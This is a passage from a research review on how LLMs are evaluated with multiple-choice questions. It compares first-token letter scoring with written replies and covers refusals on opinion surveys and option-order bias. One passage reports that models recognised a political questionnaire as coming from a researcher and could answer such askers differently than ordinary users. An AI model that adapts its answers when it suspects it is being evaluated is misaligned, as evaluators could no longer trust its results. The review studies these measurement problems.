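### Four ways of asking for a letter

One possible remedy is to tell the model more firmly what to write. Wang and colleagues compared four general instructions on the opinion questions. All four ask the model to read the question carefully and select one of the listed options, but the rest of their wording differs.

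| Level | What the instruction adds |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing |
| Medium | "only give a single letter" |
| High | "start your answer with a single letter" |
| Example | A dummy question with three placeholder options, ending "Answer: C" |

The Low and Example wordings come from the 2023 study that introduced OpinionQA, and Wang and colleagues wrote the other two. High is less strict than Medium in one respect, since it allows a reply such as "B, because...", which Medium does not. But High requires the reply to start with the answer letter, which first-token scoring depends on.

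From Low to High the mismatch rate fell for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2. Even under High, mismatches remained.

A model can disobey the instruction without producing a mismatch. When asked for its view of NATO under the Medium instruction, one model wrote "E. Somewhat favorable" and then added several lines about the limits of its knowledge. This broke the single-letter rule, but first-token scoring also picks E because the greedy reply opened with E. When a reply opens with "Sure!" instead, the scored letter may or may not match the answer the reply eventually gives.

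For five of the six models, the two answers disagreed more often under the example template than under High. The increase was especially large for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, whose answers had matched well under the other instructions. For Llama 2 70B, first-token scoring chose C on about 85% of prompts, compared with 32.1% under High. Wang and colleagues had shuffled the options, so the content of the answers doesn't explain this preference. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly over the letters.

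If all those replies had started with C, most of the written answers would have been C too. So on many of these prompts, the reply must have started with some other token, and the template had only made C more likely than the other letters.

Wang and colleagues then replaced "Answer: C" with "Answer: A/B/C", a form that the OpinionQA study had also used. Choices moved from C towards A and B, and this time the written answers moved as well. A placeholder example can therefore change the answer a user reads as well as the one the scoring program records. Wang and colleagues advise against such templates for opinion questions, which, unlike factual questions, have no correct answer that an evaluator could show as an example.

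### Why asking is not enough

An instruction is text in the prompt $x$, and the model processes it in the same forward pass as the question. It changes the next-token distribution but can't rule out any token, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. A sampled reply can therefore always begin with "Sure", however firmly the prompt forbids it.

With greedy decoding, a letter $\ell$ opens the reply only if it beats every other token. Let $o$ be the strongest competitor that is not a letter, and compare the two before and after the instruction turns the prompt from $x$ into $x'$:

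$$\log\frac{P(\ell\mid x')}{P(o\mid x')}=\log\frac{P(\ell\mid x)}{P(o\mid x)}+\Delta .$$

The quantity on the right before $\Delta$ is the gate margin of Karim and colleagues, and $\Delta$ is what the instruction adds. In the invented question from the previous section, "Sure" had a probability of 0.70 and C had 0.04, so the margin was −2.9. For C to overtake "Sure", the instruction has to multiply the ratio of C's probability to that of "Sure" by more than 17.5. If it cuts "Sure" to 0.30 and raises C to 0.20, the ratio grows almost twelvefold, but the greedy reply still opens with "Sure".

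Both the margin and $\Delta$ vary from question to question, so a given instruction will remove the mismatch on some questions but not others. This fits a mismatch rate that falls without reaching zero.

With newer models, an instruction may have to produce a much larger shift to change the most likely first token. In Kim and No's maths experiments, the tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. All other tokens together had 0.005, so the ratio of any one token's probability to the top token's would have to rise at least 199-fold for the two to be equal. A clear request for a letter may well achieve that.

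Under the formula, an instruction can also change the ranking among the letters, as "Answer: C" did, and that change affects first-token scoring whether or not the reply opens with a letter. An instruction alone can't guarantee a letter, so an evaluator who needs one has to restrict the tokens the program may select or write the beginning of the reply for the model.

### The same models, different rates

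Lyu and colleagues made a similar comparison at about the same time, with ten models from 2023. They report how often the first-token answer agrees with the written answer, which is 100% minus the mismatch rate. Wang and colleagues tested four of the same models, and the two sets of MMLU results conflict.

| Model | Agreement, Wang | Agreement, Lyu | Text accuracy, Wang | Text accuracy, Lyu | First-token accuracy, Wang | First-token accuracy, Lyu |
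|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48.6% | 81.4% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 41.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 64.7% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 47.0% | 40.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 86.8% | 84.5% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.9% (v0.1), 89.8% (v0.2) | 39.2% | 52.0%, 53.6% | 47.2% | 51.2%, 53.2% | 36.2% |

The two studies rank the models differently. In one, the small Llama model has the worst agreement between first-token and written answers of the four models, and Mistral is among the best. In the other, the small Llama model is close to the 70B model, and Mistral is far behind.

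Different versions of the Mistral model cannot account for the gap of 46 points or more between the studies. Agreement differs by only about 5 points between the two versions that Wang and colleagues tested.

Differences in how the two teams extracted answers from the replies are a more plausible explanation, since a program that misreads a model's style creates mismatches of its own. But the Llama models' text accuracies differ by no more than a point between the two studies. This doesn't prove that the teams extracted the same answers, but it makes a large difference in extraction unlikely. Mistral's text accuracy is 5 or 6 points lower in the study by Lyu and colleagues, so extraction may have contributed there. However, its first-token accuracy, which doesn't depend on extraction, is 15 to 17 points lower.

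The reading at the scored position therefore changed most, which points to the prompt. Lyu and colleagues ended their prompt with "The correct answer is" and read the probabilities of the letters directly after those words, while Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter and read the first token of the reply. A model is unlikely to continue "The correct answer is" with "Sure", and all three Llama models had higher first-token accuracy with that ending, by 2.7 to 8.3 points. The sample replies that Lyu and colleagues print also begin with "The correct answer is", which suggests that the models generated them from a prompt without that ending. If so, the first-token answers and the written answers came from slightly different prompts, and the agreement rate partly reflects that difference.

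The same ending seems to have hurt Mistral. Lyu and colleagues also tried sequence scoring, with a prompt ending "The correct answer is option". Mistral 7B Instruct then reached 53.5% on MMLU, compared with 36.2% with letters, and its scored answers matched its written answers on 56.1% of questions. Scoring letters after "is" evidently understated the model's knowledge, but the ending and the scoring rule changed together, so either could be responsible.

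The ending cannot fully explain the disagreement, however. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the same Mistral model and the same kind of prompt produced 83.3% agreement. The model found Belebele questions easier, with 67.5% right in text and 74.2% by letter, and two sets of mostly correct answers must often match. On MMLU questions, where the model was less sure, a poorly placed scored position may have had more influence on which letter ranked first. This explanation would fit the numbers, but neither study tested it.

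To test whether the two methods disagree mainly where a model is guessing, Lyu and colleagues recomputed the overlap for correct predictions only. On MMLU, it rose from 81.4% to 84.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 39.2% to 44.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct. These increases are small, so guessing explains little of the disagreement on that benchmark. On Belebele, the Mistral model's overlap rose to 96.4%.

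The effect of mismatches on accuracy varied as much as their frequency. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token letter matched its text answer on 78.1% of questions. The model scored 55.6% by text and 35.8% by letter. In the notation above, $u-v$ is 19.8 points and the mismatch rate is 21.9%, so in nearly every mismatch the text was right and the letter was wrong. Mistral v0.1, in the other study, had a mismatch rate of 15.1% and lost less than a point of accuracy.

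The two scoring methods also ranked the models more differently than they had with Wang and colleagues' prompt. Among the ten models on MMLU, the base version of Mistral 7B ranked third when scored by generated text and sixth when scored by first-token letter.

### Base models, solved examples and other languages

The ten models form five pairs, each with a base model and a tuned one. Four pair a Llama 2 or Mistral base model with its chat or instruct version, and the fifth pairs the first LLaMA with Vicuna, a chat model built on it. The tuned model's first-token answers matched its written answers more often than the base model's did in 14 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, with Mistral on MMLU the exception.

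Tuning is what produces opening phrases, but a base model's first token can also disagree with its text, because without solved examples the model may not answer the question at all. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, the two answers matched on 25.2% of MMLU questions, about the rate expected from independent guesses among four options. When Hugging Face compared base models with five solved examples in the prompt, the letter-based and generated scores were almost the same.

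Lyu and colleagues added one to five solved examples to the English Belebele questions for four models, and agreement between probabilities and generated answers fell for all four. They conclude that few-shot scores are a poorer guide to what a model writes when someone simply asks a question, as most users do. Examples may make a base model's highest-probability letter match its next written token more often, while moving both away from the reply the model gives without examples.

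Lyu and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on Belebele questions in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Swahili. The two answers agreed less often than in English, and accuracy was lower.

A mismatch rate therefore depends on the model, the questions, the prompt up to the scored position, the tokens that count as letters, the decoding method and the rule for reading replies. Two careful teams measured rates of 51.4% and 18.6% for Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, and these can both be correct because the rate depends on more than the model.

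### Newer models and the first token

Both studies tested models from 2023, and developers have since trained newer models much more heavily to follow instructions. Later studies test newer models, but each measures only part of what Wang and colleagues measured.

Cappelletti and colleagues let instruction-tuned models, most of them from 2024, choose from the full vocabulary and recorded how often the most probable first token was an option letter. They allowed up to two spaces or line breaks before the letter.

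| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA | Social IQa | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 20.4% | 69.6% | 2.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 42.6% | 35.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 34.6% | 56.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 95.7% |

These figures measure how often first-token scoring ranks answer letters when the model would have begun its reply with something else. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this happened on nine questions in ten. The figures are not agreement rates, because a reply that opens with other words may still give the top-ranked letter. Llama's top-ranked letter was still correct 63.1% of the time, so the ranking reflected a good deal of knowledge.

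Cappelletti and colleagues also tested a stricter instruction. They appended "Please answer only with", followed by the list of options, and scored the letters again. ARC-Easy, in the last two columns, is a set of simple school science questions.

| Model | MMLU, original prompt | MMLU, with instruction | ARC-Easy, original prompt | ARC-Easy, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 90.2% | 78.7% |
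| Qwen2 7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 94.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 38.6% | 81.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 57.5% | 55.9% | 95.6% | 65.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 62.1% | 57.0% | 93.6% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 92.6% | 76.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 87.8% | 73.1% |

On MMLU the instruction helped four models and hurt four. It substantially raised the score of Gemma 2 9B, which had been not far above chance. On ARC-Easy it lowered the scores of six of the eight models by between 11 and 30 points. The models knew the same science under both prompts, so the losses come from the second effect described above, in which added wording changes how the models rank the answer letters. An evaluator therefore can't infer anything about a model's knowledge from a drop in score after adding such a line.

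### Instructions to current models

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, directly tested how well six widely used models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-235B, follow a request to give only the answer. They used yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Many current models have a mode in which they reason at length before answering, which the researchers switched off where the model allowed it. They counted the replies that contained only the answer in its permitted format. They also measured the share of replies with a visible step of reasoning before the answer, as judged by another model.

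Models still wrote out reasoning under strict instructions to give only the answer. They did so least often on yes-or-no questions, more often on multiple-choice questions, and most often on open-ended ones. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-235B both wrote about an MMLU question before answering it, although the researchers had asked for only the final option. The researchers also rewrote the same question in several formats and found that listing candidate answers makes it easier to get an answer without reasoning, so multiple-choice tests are a fairly favourable setting for getting one.

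On open-ended questions, the strict instruction raised the average share of bare answers from near zero to roughly 40% in the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully disabled, and lowered their average accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed relatively stable. Lei and colleagues did not read first-token probabilities, so their results show the conditions under which a mismatch can occur, but not how often it does. The results do show that better instruction-following has not eliminated the problem.

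With other models and prompts, agreement can be complete. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, condense 240 reading passages into notes of at most 32 words. Each model then answered an exam question from its own note, choosing among A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest probability matched the greedy written answer in every case where the program could find one in the reply. This comparison excludes replies without a recognisable answer, which are the most likely mismatches, but the result is still very different from the 51.4% of Llama 2 7B. Yet the same three models put almost no probability on the permitted answers when the prompt quoted one question inside another.

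The spread is similar when language models do a simpler task, choosing a number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer is a valid bare number. For a range of 30 numbers, it reports probabilities from 0.002 to nearly 1 across instruction-tuned models and prompt conditions. In one condition with a Mistral model, the probability fell below 0.0001.

Evaluators still rely on the instruction. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), which studies how models spread probability over the options of four benchmarks, uses a system instruction to tell three small models to output only the letter. The researchers then renormalise over A, B, C and D, which hides whether a model followed the instruction. They also generate one token per question and count invalid outputs, and only that count can show whether the instruction worked.

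Surveys let researchers check models' answers against those of real people. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families predict how individual people had answered political surveys in the United States and Germany. They compared eight ways of obtaining an answer across 32 million simulated responses. One was first-token scoring with format instructions, and another let the model write freely and then had the same model classify its text. They graded each method with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here weights every response option equally.

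Ahnert and colleagues scored each method by how well it predicted people's answers. After adjustment for the model and the layout of the options, free writing scored higher than first-token scoring by 0.127 on votes in the 2016 US election, by 0.215 and 0.184 on votes in two German elections, and by 0.037 on attitudes to social change. First-token scoring came close to the other methods with larger models but did poorly with smaller ones, in line with the trend Wang and colleagues had seen in Llama 2. Part of its deficit came from invalid responses, which were most common with reasoning models, even though Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities only after the reasoning had ended. The gaps in score do not measure how often the two methods disagreed, but there would have been no gaps if the methods had always chosen the same option.

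### A mismatch without an opener

The two answers can also disagree often when a model follows the required format perfectly. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, on multiple-choice questions about medical pictures. The model learned to write its letter between an opening and a closing tag, with no "Sure" and no explanation. The highest-scoring option differed from the written answer on 906 of 1,500 validation questions (60.4%). Without the pictures, the rate was 76.4%, about the rate expected if letters were picked at random.

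The cause was the angle bracket that ends the opening tag. The model's vocabulary contains tokens that join this bracket to a letter, and the model wrote one of these. The scoring program supplied the bracket first and then compared the probabilities of the letters on their own. The resulting text looks identical on the screen, but the model used a different sequence of tokens.

Wang then read the scores at the joined tokens, along the path the model had taken. In all 13,500 recorded replies, from three versions of the model, the written answer now had the highest score or tied for it. The correction also eliminated an apparent advantage of one training method, which had seemed to make the model rely more on the picture.

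## Refusals and questions of opinion

A written reply can also differ from the scored letter because the reply does not choose an option. This happens most when researchers give models opinion surveys, because developers train many models not to take sides on politics or morals. First-token scoring then records an opinion that does not appear in the written reply.

### Two ways to refuse

Many survey questions from the Pew Research Center list "Refused" among their options, and a model can choose it. Wang and colleagues asked one model how much confidence it had in the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and it selected "Refused" and wrote that it wanted to stay impartial. A model can also decline in its own words. On a question about the European Union, a model wrote that it had no personal opinions and offered to help find information, although "Refused" was on the list. Wang and colleagues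 counted both kinds of reply as refusals.

First-token scoring can register only the listed options, so it returns one of them even when the model's written reply is a refusal. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with "I". *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no", cites a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot".

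The next-token distribution contains evidence of a refusal in the probabilities of tokens other than the option letters. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) plots three small models' first-token log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and refusals form a group clearly separate from ordinary replies.

### How OpinionQA derives a view

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of first-token scoring for opinions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They turned 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys into the OpinionQA dataset and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they read the model's probabilities for the option labels, set "Refused" aside and renormalised the rest. They treated the result, $D_m(q)$, as the model's distribution of opinions on question $q$, and compared it with $D_H(q)$, the distribution of answers from the American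 public or one of 60 groups within it.

Most Pew options form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the comparison should penalise a distant answer more than a neighbouring one. Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the options in order and use the 1-Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest total of probability moved times steps moved that turns one distribution into the other. With $N$ options the distance is at most $N-1$, and the alignment over a set of questions $Q$ is

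$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_m(q),D_H(q))}{N-1}\right).$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match. "Refused" has no natural place on such a scale, which is why they left it out. They measured refusal separately, as that label's share of the probability on all labels. If E is the "Refused" option,

$$\text{refusal}(q)=\frac{P(E\mid x)}{\sum_{o\in\{A,B,C,D,E\}}P(o\mid x)}.$$

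Neither formula counts refusals written in free text. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" with probability 0.80, and 95% of those replies decline to answer. The other first-token probabilities are 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.02 for C, 0.01 for D and 0.02 for E, "Refused". If a reply that starts with a letter is counted as choosing that option, 78% of the model's sampled replies are refusals, but the refusal formula gives 10%. The opinion distribution puts 56% on A and 28% on B, and if the public were split evenly over the four options, the alignment on this question would be 0.72. This value has the same weight in the average as one from a question the model always answers.

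Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability the models put on the answer options, excluding "Refused". The average was at least 30% for every model and notably high for the tuned ones. They considered this reasonable, though Guo and colleagues later used a minimum of 50%. The check matters because the findings were striking. OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and one of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether these leanings would also appear in free text.

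### Refusals in letters and refusals in text

By this measure, the three largest tuned OpenAI models refused between 1.8% and 3.8% of the time, close to the 1.5% of Pew's human respondents. The other six models scored between 13% and 21%. These higher figures may not reflect reluctance to answer, since a model that spread its probability evenly over five labels would score 20%. Santurkar and colleagues noted that developers encourage tuned models to avoid contentious positions, yet the models rarely did so in a multiple-choice format.

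Wang and colleagues read the replies and found many more refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused up to 51.4% of the opinion prompts, the highest rate of their six models. (Its mismatch rate on MMLU is also 51.4%, by coincidence.) Larger Llama 2 models refused less often, with the 70B model below 10%, and the Mistral models generally refused less. Mistral 7B v0.2 refused more often than v0.1, probably because its developers had added stronger safeguards. Stricter instructions generally reduced refusals, and every model except Llama 2 7B refused most under the loosest instructions.

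The scoring method can't explain all of the difference between the two studies. Santurkar and colleagues tested older models with a bare quiz prompt and used all 1,498 questions, many of them about the respondent's own life. Wang and colleagues tested chat models on public issues only, where refusals are more likely.

Refusals don't account for all the mismatches. Llama 2 7B's first-token letter disagreed with its written reply on 66.2% of opinion prompts. Even if every refusal caused a mismatch, refusals would explain mismatches on at most 51.4% of prompts. On at least 14.8%, then, the letter did not match a reply that did not refuse. For the 70B model under the example template, refusals contributed little to the high mismatch rate.

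Refusals accounted for even less of the mismatch on MMLU. For *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues labelled 800 of Llama 2 7B's replies by hand and found 99 refusals (12%). If that sample is typical, refusals explain at most a quarter of the model's 51.4% mismatch rate on the benchmark. Gemma 7B had a mismatch rate of 56.8% but no refusals among 300 labelled replies.

Giving the model a letter for refusing doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added three options to the MMLU questions: "Refuse", "I do not know" and "No correct answer". For Llama 2 13B, 14.2% of first-token answers went to the new options, but these answers were split fairly evenly among the three, which suggests that the model ranked them more or less by chance. Most of Llama 2 7B's written refusals remained refusals whether or not the list included an option to refuse.

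### The 895 questions with no answer

Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in one MMLU subject, "moral scenarios". Each of its 895 questions describes two short situations and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong.

Graded by its text, the model therefore got none right. First-token scoring gave it an ordinary accuracy for the subject, since some letter always ranks first and is sometimes correct. The text also produced a perfect result on a measure of selection bias, the tendency to favour an option for its label or position. That measure uses the recall of each letter, $r_k$, which is the share of questions with correct answer $k$ that the model gets right, and takes the standard deviation over the four letters:

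$$\sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac14\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}(r_k-\bar r)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean recall. A model that favours A will have a high $r_A$ and lower values elsewhere. For a model that answers nothing, all four recalls are zero, and so is $\sigma$. A model that answered every question correctly would get the same score. Here zero bias means only that there were no choices to be biased.

Which accuracy to report depends on the claim. Zero correctly describes the model's behaviour, because it gave no answers to these questions with this prompt. That score is not evidence that the model can't tell right from wrong in the scenarios. First-token accuracy is a better guide to what the model knows, but only if it clearly exceeds the 25% expected from guessing.

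The difference between letter answers and written answers also matters for tests of dangerous knowledge. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two open models often refused questions in open-ended form but almost never refused the same questions when asked for a letter. The letter score therefore measured what the models knew, but not whether they would refuse.

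Counting refusals as errors combines how often a model refuses with how often its answers are wrong. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on MMLU when scored on its written answers. If it refused 12% of all the questions, the rate in the labelled sample, it was right on about 47% of those it did not refuse. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

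### The Political Compass Test with and without force

Opinion questions have no correct answer to check the model's letter against, so a forced choice is harder to interpret. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

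Röttger and colleagues tested ten chat models from 2023, using text generated at temperature zero rather than first-token probabilities. In the unforced condition, they showed each model the proposition and the four options and asked for its opinion without telling it to pick an option. They counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one option.

| Model | Valid replies, unforced |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 75.8% |
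| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 45.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 1 reply of 62 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), both GPT-4 versions, Zephyr 7B | none |

Most of the invalid replies were not strict refusals. Two of the researchers read 100 of them. The model stressed in 95 that it could not hold an opinion, but it argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22. It refused to answer in only 6. A classifier with a single "refused" category would lose most of that content, and scoring only the four answer letters loses all of it.

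Next they tried four forcing prompts of rising severity. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the most severe added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral v0.1 now gave valid replies every time, and both GPT-3.5 versions did so at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included threats. Both GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid replies to any of the prompts. First-token scoring would have produced 62 answers from any of these models if their letter probabilities were available, so it forces answers more strongly than even the most severe prompt.

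For the last comparison, Röttger and colleagues had the two most compliant models, Mistral v0.1 and the later GPT-3.5, write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. These prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the main change was from choosing an option to writing free text. GPT-4 classified the texts and agreed with human readers on at least 99% of a sample. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition.

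Of the switches that affected the economic axis, 66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral went from left to right. On the social axis, 84.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for Mistral went from authoritarian to libertarian. Every switch was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may agree more often when choosing from a list, and the political shift may be a by-product of that.

### Does a forced choice reveal a hidden leaning?

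Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced to choose is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. Researchers who force choices reply that training has taught the model to hide a leaning, and that forcing a choice reveals it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on more practical grounds. It concedes that fixed options miss much of what a model would write, but says they are useful for large comparisons and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on many questionnaires.

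Two papers support the reply. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models questions about social groups with and without an option to abstain. The models used the option, but having it rarely shifted their preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and the answers they still gave were distributed much as before. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) addresses the worry that models tend to agree with any proposition. It classifies 36 of the 62 Political Compass propositions as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would land on the right. All six models it tested landed strongly on the left.

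If the leaning belongs to the model and not to the test, it should survive a change of wording. Röttger and colleagues introduced the multiple-choice question in ten equivalent ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" or its "perspective". Mistral and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings, but their positions within it varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23.

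A model's political leaning should also show in its other decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this with two Swiss instruments. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. On its policy questions, models agreed most with parties on the left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 real referendum proposals and asked for a yes or no. One refused nearly all of them. For the other eight, the average correlation between a party's position from left to right and the model's agreement with it was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, where agreement peaked in the centre. Both instruments forced a choice, yet a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes ($\rho=-0.25$, $p=0.55$), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Grok voted no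 on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%, each at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones.

The evidence from free text is mixed. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) had an instruction-tuned model complete 84 open-ended political prompts and got balanced text every time. It suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from the forced format. But according to its subtitle, alignment training leaves "partisan structure intact", which is close to what defenders of forced choice believe. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of them, while Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38. Some models therefore take sides without being forced to, though the counts don't show a left or right lean because the propositions varied in political direction.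 *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists earlier studies in which forced choice weakened a model's apparent values, strengthened them or made little difference.

Models may also answer a questionnaire differently because they recognise it as one. In the audit of six models, researchers asked the models to describe the person most likely to be asking. Of the 353 descriptions, 94% were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and 91% named the multiple-choice format as the clue. A model that adapts to its audience could give such a person different answers than it gives an ordinary user.

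On balance, forcing a model to choose does measure something, since the left lean of the Political Compass results is too consistent to be noise. But the lean describes what a model picks when it has to pick, and the Swiss votes and the free texts show that it may tell us little about anything else. A study that reports the lean should also report how often the model declined to answer when it was free to.

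### How often current models refuse

Recent refusal rates vary widely. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each. They asked for a number on the survey's scale but read the answers from free text, citing Wang and colleagues to justify this.

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
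| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% |

Newer versions of a model do not consistently refuse more or less often than older ones. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 refused less than half as often as GPT-5.2. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Most of these dealt with controversial topics or specific institutions, so the comparison covers the milder part of the survey.

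Models can refuse most of the time when political questions are sharper. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT refused 7% of the time on abortion, while five other systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time. Barmettler told models to reply with exactly one of Smartvote's four answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused 83.6% of the questions. On the referendums, it refused 98% of the short German summaries, 54% of the same summaries in Romansh, and 13% of the German texts with full background and arguments. Grok, by contrast, refused more when the text was longer. Barmettler's program counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so some of the replies it counted may have contained a choice.

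With rates like these, how a study treats refusals can decide its result. In the abortion audit, every system except GPT looked balanced if refusals counted as moderate answers, but the replies that took a position tended to follow the user's politics. A refusal is not a moderate opinion, and *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) similarly argues that a middle option such as "maybe" on a questionnaire is no substitute for an option not to answer. Leaving refusals out can also distort the results, because the models that remain may be the ones most willing to make confident predictions. When *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict candidates' favourability in the 2024 US election, Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

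If a model refuses a share $\rho$ of questions and answers yes to a share $y$ of the rest, its share of yes answers, had it answered every question, would lie between $(1-\rho)y$ and $(1-\rho)y+\rho$. The width of this range is the refusal rate. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh summaries and voted yes on 82% of the others, so its range runs from 48% to 90%. In German it voted yes on 17%, which is below that range, so Barmettler's finding that the language changed Mistral's votes holds however one counts the Romansh refusals. Gemini refused 98% in German, so its range covers almost every possible result.

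## Sensitivity to option order and wording

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change which answer a model picks. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct option of every MMLU question to the same letter. LLaMA-30B, a base model, scored 68.2% with the correct answer always at A and 41.2% with it always at D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9% (at D) to 74.2% (at C). They used first-token scoring for the open models, but GPT-3.5's interface didn't return probabilities, so they checked the first token it generated instead.

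They attribute these swings to selection bias, the preference for a label or position described in the previous section.

### Two measures

Counting how often a model picks each letter is a poor test of selection bias, because a benchmark may have more correct answers at C than at A. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed using the standard deviation of recall across the letters, often called RStd, which is the measure applied to moral scenarios in the previous section.

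LLaMA-30B's accuracy was 68.2% when the correct answer was moved to A, 54.1% at B, 50.1% at C and 41.2% at D. These accuracies have a mean of 53.4% and a standard deviation (RStd) of 9.7 points. The reported RStd with the questions in their original order was 8.5 points. A model that always answers A would have an RStd of 43.3 points.

When options stay in their original order, each letter's recall is measured on a different set of questions, so differences between the questions can look like a letter bias. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had models rate each option from 0 to 100 on its own, without showing letters or the other options. The models could not favor a letter, yet GPT-4.1 mini got 77.4% right where the correct answer was originally at D and at least 83.5% at every other letter. The cause was answers such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone and were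 nearly always at D. Without them, accuracy at D rose to 82.6%. Rotating the options so that each question's correct answer appears once at every letter removes the problem.

The second measure needs no answer key. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffle a question's options several times, record which option the model chooses by its content, and compute the entropy of the choices:

$$H=-\sum_{a}P(a)\log_2P(a),$$

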